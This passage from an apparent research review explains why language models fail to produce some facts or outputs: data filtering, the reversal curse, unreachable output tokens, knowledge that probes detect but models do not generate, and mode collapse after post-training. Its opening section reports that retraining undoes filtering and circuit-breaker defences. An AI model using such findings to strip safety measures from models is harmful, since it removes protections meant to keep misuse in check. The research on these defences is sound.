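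Every method in the table eventually failed. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. Quick recovery on unrelated text remains strong evidence that the knowledge was present. Slow recovery makes absence more likely, but establishing absence also requires knowing what was in the training data.

### Missing knowledge and intact skills

A filtered model may still be able to use information missing from its training data if that information appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had not removed their ability to find answers in a passage. An assistant that can search the web could find the missing information itself.

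Circuit breaking had the opposite weakness. Retraining soon undid it, although treated models often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models and also supplied the abstract, none of the defences held.

Filtering also seems to work much better for facts than for manners and tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which toxic text was filtered out of the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along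 with a harmful request and can put such behaviour together from ordinary language. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, but it fits the results so far. If they are right, a data gap is a more plausible explanation for a missing scientific fact than for a missing joke, opinion or criticism of a ruler, since a model can compose those from material that appears in many other documents.

Removing material on a subject from a model's training can have only a small effect if the model's related skills are strong. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and announced that it would publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about hacking from part of the model's training while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*,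 K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. Although the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, the model still passed most of the test.

The Indian Express reports that the new model outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, even after the deletions. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same abilities as understanding and repairing it, so most of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at programming in general.

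Moonshot also made the deletions late in training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training, and from the reinforcement learning tasks. The base model may well have been trained on text about software vulnerabilities before that. The missing 9.5 points could therefore reflect facts that K3.1 Pro never learned, or a lack of practice in using facts that it did learn. Retraining the model on ordinary programming tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because a quick rise in the hacking score would suggest that it had already learned the facts.

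## Outputs blocked by the prediction objective or the output layer

A model fails on a subject if every text about it is deleted from the training data, but models also fail on facts they have read many times and can state correctly, when asked about them from another direction. The likely cause is an inductive bias of the training method or the architecture. The best-studied case involves the order in which a text mentions two things. A more unusual case involves the network's last layer, whose geometry can prevent a token from ever being the most likely choice.

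### Facts learned in one direction only

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question about B with A. They invented celebrities, so that no model could have met the facts before. One of them is Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 30 facts that always gave the name first and 30 that always gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. Then they asked about the facts in new wordings and in both orders:

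| Order in the training text | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because reproducing a description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.)

An accuracy of zero could hide some weak learning, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities the models assigned to names. Given a description, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This was true in all 12 training runs, across four model sizes. Larger models and more data didn't help. Neither did adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the models that such statements can be reversed.

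They then tested GPT-4 on real people, asking for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

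This is weaker evidence than the results with invented names, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked for this with Llama-1 base models, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The failure can therefore occur without post-training, which counts against calling it suppression.

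### Why predicting B after A does not teach A after B

The result can look mathematically impossible. By Bayes' rule,

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B)

so if training raises the probability of B given A and leaves P(A) and P(B) alone, the probability of A given B has to rise as well. But this holds for a single distribution over pairs of things, and a language model has a distribution over strings of text. "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. A model can give one a high probability and the other a low one without contradicting itself.

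If a model were only a lookup table, it would have one row of next-token probabilities for every possible beginning. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington would change the row for "Daphne Barrington is" and leave the row for "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" unchanged. A real network uses the same weights for all texts, so a change made for one beginning could carry over to another. Berglund and colleagues sketch why this mostly doesn't happen. Storing information about the film in the network's representation of Daphne Barrington helps predict the next words of the training sentence, but storing information about her in the representation of the film doesn't, so the update isn't pushed toward doing so.

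Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, a simplified form of the architecture behind nearly all language models. A matrix holds the model's score for every combination of input and output. Many matrices fit the training facts perfectly, including some that would also answer the reverse questions. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards a matrix with the smallest possible nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. That matrix gives all the candidate names the same score when the question is reversed, so the model can only guess.

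A model can learn that "son of" reverses "father of" and still answer much less accurately when a question reverses the order of the names. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. Most families appeared with both statements, "X is the father of Y" and "Y is the son of X", but the test families appeared only with the first. Under good training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of X?" correctly for the test families more than 95% of the time, which required learning how the two relations are related. That question keeps X before Y, as in the training text. When the question put Y first, accuracy dropped substantially.

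Models can also reverse a fact of the form "A is B" when the prompt contains it. Berglund and colleagues put the statement about each invented celebrity into the prompt and asked the reverse question, and every size of GPT-3 they tried, down to 350 million parameters, answered between 97% and 100% correctly. When the prompt contains both names, the network only has to copy one of them. It fails when the text so far contains only B and it has to retrieve A from its weights.

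### What the repairs say about the cause

The most direct fix is to change the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the backwards copy. The example above would become something like "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. An ordinary network can therefore learn the reverse link through next-token prediction if the data contain it. The problem survives training on trillions of tokens, which Golovneva and colleagues attribute to the long tail of rare words and names. Most facts are rare, and many probably appear in only one order on the entire internet.

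Ma and colleagues found that a model can learn to answer some reverse questions without training on the reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about whom Alice married. A model with one billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reverse questions, compared with almost none before. Their proof attributes the improvement to the same preference for small matrices that produces the failure on the original data. Once the matrix also has to map each name to itself, the smallest one that fits the data gives the right name the highest score in reverse. The proof relies on an idealised assumption that the network represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", and the model still failed on at least half of the reverse questions.

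Other repairs change the objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks from the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in many ways besides their objectives, so it is more informative that fine-tuning Llama with a modified objective raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

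Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of such objectives enables models to answer reverse questions. They hid words in the training text and trained models to restore them. On held-out facts about invented celebrities, BERT, an older model built for this task, answered 86.4% of reverse questions, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.0%. When they repeated the training without ever hiding A, the item that the reverse question asks for, both scores fell to zero. Evidently, seeing text on both sides is not enough, and the model must also be trained to predict A from B.

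Even the repaired models don't seem to store a fact as one thing that they can read from either end. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states for a fact and for its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some unrelated fact. The training appears to have added a second one-way link. (A more complicated connection could exist that this kind of classifier would miss.)

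The architecture also matters. Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for this. In training, the model learns to fill a blank before "is B", but the reverse question puts the blank after "B is", and learning one doesn't automatically teach the other.

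To find out what makes it transfer, they trained one-layer models on strings in which a lowercase symbol always preceded its uppercase partner, and then asked for the lowercase symbol with the uppercase one placed first. A left-to-right model scored 0%. For the blank-filling model, they changed only the position encoding, the method by which the network keeps track of where each token stands. These are the scores on strings of ten tokens:

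| Position encoding | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotary (RoPE), the usual choice today | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With absolute positions, the information a token passes on depends on its position, so what the network learns from B on the right is of little use when B is on the left. With rotary encoding or a distance penalty, position affects only how much attention B receives, and the link from B to A is the same on both sides. All three models had the same data and objective, and all learned the trained order almost perfectly, so the difference between them is clear evidence of inductive bias. The models are tiny, but Jeon and colleagues saw the same signs in LLaDA, a large diffusion model, where training on one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other,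 though never to the level of the trained order. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion models.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers trained on left-to-right prediction can learn to reverse facts. They trained standard transformers on invented facts in which each person or thing had its own single symbol. The training data included many facts in both orders, from which the models could learn the rule. On held-out facts, the models usually ranked the correct reverse answer first, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer) of about 0.95. When Wang and Sun gave the same kind of entities two-part names, like first names and surnames, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

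Wang and Sun argue that transformers fail to reverse facts because they represent a person named in the input in their lower layers and a person they are about to name in their upper layers, and never learn that the two are the same. Similar names make this worse, because a training update for one person also shifts the representations of others. When Wang and Sun had the model predict the representation of the next entity instead of its name, it began to reverse facts, though deeper models did so less well.

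Training data, objective and architecture each contribute to a model's failure to answer reversed questions. Next-token prediction on text that states a fact in only one direction does not train the model to answer the reverse question. Whether the model can still answer it depends on how the network represents names and positions. Training on reversed text is the most dependable fix because it teaches the reverse direction without relying on transfer from the original one.

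### Reverse questions in newer models

The failure has become smaller in leading models but has not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about Wikipedia facts in both directions. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original passage, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without intermediate reasoning. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

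These figures aren't comparable with the near-zero scores for invented celebrities. Wikipedia facts appear in many other texts, some of which will mention the two names in the opposite order, so a model may have learned both directions separately.

In a multiple-choice format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have a two-way association and merely fail to recall it. The same result could also occur if the models stored the fact but had no direct link from the club to the band. Once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and follow the link it learned to the Boardwalk. Reasoning may work in a similar way, if the model writes down a few candidate bands and checks each one.

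The wording of a question can also block a fact, even when the names appear in the same order as in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model invented capitals in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." It completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly, even after training four times as long. They first trained another copy of the model on five ways of asking about unrelated facts, then gave it identical training on the new capitals. This copy completed the list-style prompt correctly 97.7% of the time, although it had never seen that exact form.

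Jang and colleagues took the model's internal state just before the answer from a prompt whose wording worked and inserted it into one whose wording didn't. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, so the model had clearly learned the fact but had trouble retrieving it. It is less certain that the same is true of invented facts tested in reverse, because the right name was no more probable than a random one.

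### Tokens that can never be the most likely choice

The output layer could block an answer in a different way. The network summarises the text so far in a hidden state, a list of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. To get a token's logit, the output layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Some models also add a fixed number for each token, called the bias term. The hidden state often has only a few hundred or a few thousand entries, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck.

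The smallest example has one dimension and three tokens, with vectors −1, 0 and 1 and no bias term. If the hidden state is the number x, the logits are −x, 0 and x. The middle token's probability is

1 / (e⁻ˣ + 1 + eˣ)

Since e⁻ˣ + eˣ is at least 2, this probability is at most one third, which it reaches only at x = 0, where all three tokens tie.

| Hidden state x | Token −1 | Token 0 | Token 1 |
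|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% |

No text can make the middle token the single most likely one, whatever the rest of the network does, so greedy decoding will never produce it, except perhaps in an exact tie. Sampling will still produce it about a quarter of the time at x = 1.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions when a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Geometrically, the token's vector lies inside the shape whose corners are the outermost tokens' vectors.

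A small change can unblock a token. In the example, a bias of 1 for the middle token gives it a probability of 57.6% at x = 0. Adding a second dimension helps even more, because any number of token vectors can sit on a circle, where each is a corner of their convex hull and has the highest logit when the hidden state points straight at it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes more generally that the bottleneck need not affect greedy decoding at all, and looks for its harm in training instead.

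### A count of unreachable tokens

Whether a real model has tokens that can never be its top choice depends on where training puts the token vectors. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for a hidden state that would make it the top choice. If the search failed, they used an exact method that either found such a state or proved that none existed within realistic bounds.

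None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one collection whose models had 512 dimensions. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and scraps of garbled text. Only two, "erecti" and a capitalised piece of the Russian word for "preliminary", were recognisable parts of words. Since a model can usually spell the same word with other tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no noticeable effect on translations. They also found that when the vectors for 10,000 tokens are placed at random, unreachable tokens stop appearing at around 30 dimensions, far fewer than any of these models had.

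These models are old and mostly small, so a clean result for GPT-2 doesn't prove anything about a model released in 2026. Grivas and colleagues also suggest that it may be hard to train a model to output tokens that are reachable in principle but score highest only in a tiny region of hidden states. Rare tokens were the hardest for their search to reach.

Later work has tested the bottleneck more broadly by examining which full probability distributions a model can produce. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a model needs at least 2k dimensions to split its probability evenly among any k tokens and give almost none to the rest. For k = 1, that means two dimensions, which matches the circle. A model with 2,560 dimensions therefore cannot produce some even splits among more than 1,280 tokens, though real text may never require those splits.

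*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) took the frequencies of next tokens after a sample of contexts in real text and computed how well a 2,560-dimensional output layer could match them if the rest of the network imposed no limits. The match was far better than even the largest trained models achieved, so the output layer's limited dimension explains little of those models' error on this sample. Matching a larger sample might require more dimensions.

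### A learned habit and a geometric limit

The reversal curse is a common failure and an inductive bias, because weights that would let a model answer questions in both directions exist, but ordinary training on one-way text doesn't find them. Different data, a different objective or a different position encoding can help training find such weights. An investigator who saw only a finished assistant fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could easily blame privacy training, even though the base model would have failed too.

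An unreachable token is a stricter kind of block, since no prompt can make the model produce it unless the output layer changes. But it is a poor explanation for almost anything a user would notice. Jokes, opinions and true answers can be worded in many ways, and losing one token would remove only the wordings that need it.

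## Correct facts that a model recognises but does not generate

Some models that cannot say which band first played at the Boardwalk can still pick Oasis from a list. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on ordinary questions. A probe on a model's internal states often ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than the model's own output probabilities did. For some questions, the probe put the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

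This is suppression only if the probe's ranking reflects something the model knows and training made the answer rare.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it can change with the wording of the question or the decoder settings. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and compare every correct candidate with every incorrect one. Their measure, K, is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

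Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and there are five candidate answers. "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are correct, and "Lyon", "Marseille" and "London" are wrong, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Ranking, highest score first | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Lyon, Marseille, London, the city of Paris | 3 of 6 | 50% |
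| Lyon, Paris, the city of Paris, Marseille, London | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Paris, the city of Paris, Lyon, Marseille, London | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The second ranking has a higher K than the first even though its top answer is wrong, because K also measures how well the model recognises other wordings of the right answer. Only the third ranking counts as perfect knowledge.

K depends on where the scores come from. For external knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores based on the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. For internal knowledge, they used a probe, which estimates whether a candidate answer is correct from the hidden state the network computes for the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if internal K is clearly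 higher than the best external K. If the output probabilities produced the second ranking in the table and the probe produced the third, external K would be 67 and internal K would be 100, a relative gap of 50%.

### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues tested four kinds of fact that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a recording's label and a book's author. They put about 1,700 questions to each of three assistants and sampled 1,000 short answers per question. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates. A separate language model marked each candidate right or wrong.

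Internal K was higher than the best external K for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, and 40% across all three. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

Asking the model to check an answer always gave the best external score. One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to check candidates, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98.0% probability of being correct. Only the probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

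For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain much of this, at least for the questions about spouses, where the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average.

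The practical gain from the probe was small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score answered 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest output probability gave 22.3%. If the candidates had always included the reference answer, choosing by probe would have reached 32.0%. But perfect selection from only the answers the models generated would have reached 44.3%, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models had produced. Some of those may have been lucky guesses.

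### Correct answers among the runners-up

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for correct but unselected answers without training a probe. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the k highest-scoring tokens matches the right answer. On questions about the most popular entries in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8% correctly with greedy decoding. Its Hits@5 was 48.3% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%.

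These figures probably overstate what the model knows, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "lymph" matches "Olympia". Some such coincidences are likely among 100 tokens, and Tao and colleagues don't report how often the same tokens would match a wrong answer. Oddly, on questions about books with k = 100, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8% and the much larger Llama 3 70B only 44.2%.

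A second experiment is more convincing because the models had to write out the answer. The prompt told them to say "unsure" if they didn't know. Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, added the best remaining token to the prompt, and let the model continue. On the popular DBpedia questions, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. Some of the recovered answers may be guesses, and the accuracy figures don't show how many wrong guesses came with them. Because the prompt offered the "unsure" option, which Tao and colleagues describe as suppressing correct answers, the result is not evidence that training suppressed them.

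The two papers find correct answers in different parts of the model. In Tao and colleagues' study, the right token often has a high score in the output layer, and a different decoding rule or a few more samples might select it. In the extreme cases from *Inside-Out*, 1,000 samples did not produce the correct answer, and the evidence that the model knows it comes from the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues would count a high-scoring token as external knowledge. They call knowledge hidden only if the probe ranks answers better than all three scores based on output probabilities.

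### Does a probe reveal knowledge or add it?

A probe is trained, so it could answer from facts in its training examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions and kept the subjects and answers of those questions out of the test. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word frequencies or the network's input vectors for the words. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, and the probe scored 64.0%. The probe therefore doesn't seem to have got its answers from the training questions, though its score is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

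They also tried to make the probe learn which answer is correct, not just whether the model is confident. They trained it only on questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer that the same model gave at a high temperature. If they had instead mixed the model's right and wrong answers to different questions, the probe could have learned to detect questions the model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help to rank several answers to one question.

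Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, present the main challenge to this kind of evidence. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them altered to be invalid. It answered "yes" every time. A probe given one valid and one invalid conclusion would score the valid one higher about 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" would do so 89% of the time. Much of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore present in the output logits. The difference was larger for valid conclusions but always positive, so the model never answered "no". Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the hidden states. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the output logits ranked conclusions almost as well as the probe did, at 98.0% against 98.9%.

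A bias of this kind can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's logit for "correct" doesn't change their order. Ties may account for some of the gap, though. K counts a tie, such as the identical scores for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", as a failure, and a model that rates nearly every answer correct may produce many ties.

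Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names contain fewer such clues, and *Inside-Out* found nothing useful in them with text-only classifiers.

A probe might also respond to plausibility, for example by scoring a Norwegian name higher as the spouse of a Norwegian skier. The wrong candidates in *Inside-Out* came from the models themselves, so many were probably plausible too, which makes plausibility less useful for identifying the correct answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a control that would help, comparing a probe on the model's own states with the best predictor that relies on outside sources. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of outputs and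 probes for rarely checking what was in a model's training data. With an open training set, researchers could check whether the data included the fact that Volvo Buses built the B58.

The controls make it likely that the hidden states contain some information about which answer is right, but not that the model could use this information to produce the answer.

### Recognition and recall

A probe reads the network's state after the network has processed both the question and a candidate answer, so the network doesn't have to find the answer itself. People also find recognition easier than recall, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Some of the missing answers may be cases of the reversal curse, for example if the training text usually mentions Volvo Buses before the B58. Nobody has tested how many of the 7.2% are due to the reversal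 curse.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may just be knowledge that a model can recall in some contexts but not others. Their results for rare facts fit this account. Given the original passages, Gemini 3 Pro could complete 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. When it had to answer questions about the facts it could complete, without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

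By reasoning before answering, models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they could complete but not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they could not complete. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they have already stored, although they may also have less related knowledge from which to work out the others. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by several of the researchers behind *Inside-Out*, identifies two mechanisms. Generating extra tokens gives the network more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. However, invented facts in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely.

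These results make 1,000 failed attempts less conclusive than they seem. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and told the models to return only the answer. If the prompt itself makes the answer hard to produce, sampling repeatedly from that prompt is a weak way to elicit it. Rewording the questions or letting the models reason first might have produced some of the answers that never appeared.

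### Failed retrieval or suppression

*Inside-Out* does not show that post-training made the missing answers rarer, because it tested only models that had already been post-trained. Gekhman and colleagues propose that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer or favour fluent answers over accurate ones, but they present this as a hypothesis for future work. The base models may have been just as unlikely to generate the missing answers.

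Villuri and colleagues tested base models on their logic task. The smallest already answered "yes" almost every time, so post-training was not the source of the problem. The base model with 4 billion parameters had no such bias. This is only indirect evidence about facts, because a bias towards "yes" is different from failing to produce a name.

For now, the missing answers are best described as learned but hard to retrieve, though confidence that the model learned them depends on how much one trusts the probe. Developers also have no obvious reason to train a model to hide the manufacturer of a bus, whereas they might have one for a politically sensitive subject.

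A direct test would measure the probability that the base model gives each reference answer for the questions in the 7.2%, with a few sample questions in the prompt so that it answers in the right format. If the base model gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 5% and the assistant gave it 0.01%, post-training would have suppressed an answer that the model could once produce. If both probabilities were tiny, the difficulty would have begun in pretraining.

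## Loss of variety after post-training

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot being asked five times, "Tell me a joke about coffee." Each time, it answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five responses with their probabilities, the chatbot produces five different jokes, including one about cold brew as coffee that took a gap year. The model can write other coffee jokes, but it rarely does when asked for just one.

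This is mode collapse, and it also occurs in newer models and on simpler requests. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. Researchers know more about the origin of this loss than about that of the missing facts described in *Inside-Out*, because they have measured variety in base models and after each later stage of training.

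### How a preference for familiar text narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate responses to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process. When raters choose between two equally funny jokes, they pick the more familiar one slightly more often. Training on these choices then rewards the model more for familiar jokes.

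Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of familiarity, because the base model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for ideal training under a KL penalty gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp((true quality + α × log(base probability)) / β)

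The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which turns the bias into a power of the base probability:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to one.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.05, the exponent is 11 and the first joke's probability rises to about 99.6%.

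| Joke | Base model | After training, β = 0.25 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 99.6% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 0.4% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 0.004% |

Without the bias, the three jokes would have earned equal rewards and kept their original proportions.

Raising probabilities to the third power has the same effect as sampling whole responses at a temperature of one third. A temperature of 3 would therefore restore the original proportions of the three jokes, but it would also weaken the effect of quality, changing the last factor from exp(true quality / β) to exp(true quality / (α + β)). In the example with β = 0.25, a joke whose true quality is one point higher than that of an equally familiar joke would be about 4 times as likely instead of 55 times, so bad jokes would become more common along with unusual ones.

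### Do raters have this bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure familiarity and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

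This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality rather than familiarity.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for responses of *n* tokens becomes 1 + α/(*n*β). For a joke of 20 tokens with α = 0.57, that is about 1.3 when β = 0.1 and 3.9 when β = 0.01. So the bias can cause a large collapse only if the penalty is weak or the responses are short.

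### Collapse without biased raters

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's outputs when the reward has no bias towards familiar text. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer.

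Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. But the ideal solution would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so that solution can't explain why 2 disappeared or why a run would settle on 2. Chance probably contributed, because if a batch happens to contain more 1s, training reinforces 1 more often, and the next batch will contain even more.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward. Among the sufficiently good responses in a batch, the method picks the one with the highest base probability as an anchor. Every other good response then receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus:

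β × (log(anchor's base probability) − log(response's base probability))

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it was in the base model. In the formula for the ideal solution, the bonus exactly cancels the response's base probability, so all good responses end up equally likely. The bonus resembles typicality bias with the sign reversed. Setting α to −β makes the exponent 1 + α/β zero, so the base probability term equals one for every good response.

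With this change, many runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often and still learned the correct format. The result was less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot on ordinary conversations. The number of functionally different answers per question was between 4.1 and 4.6, up from 3.9 with one standard method, but a separate measure of variety in meaning barely changed and stayed below that of the starting model.

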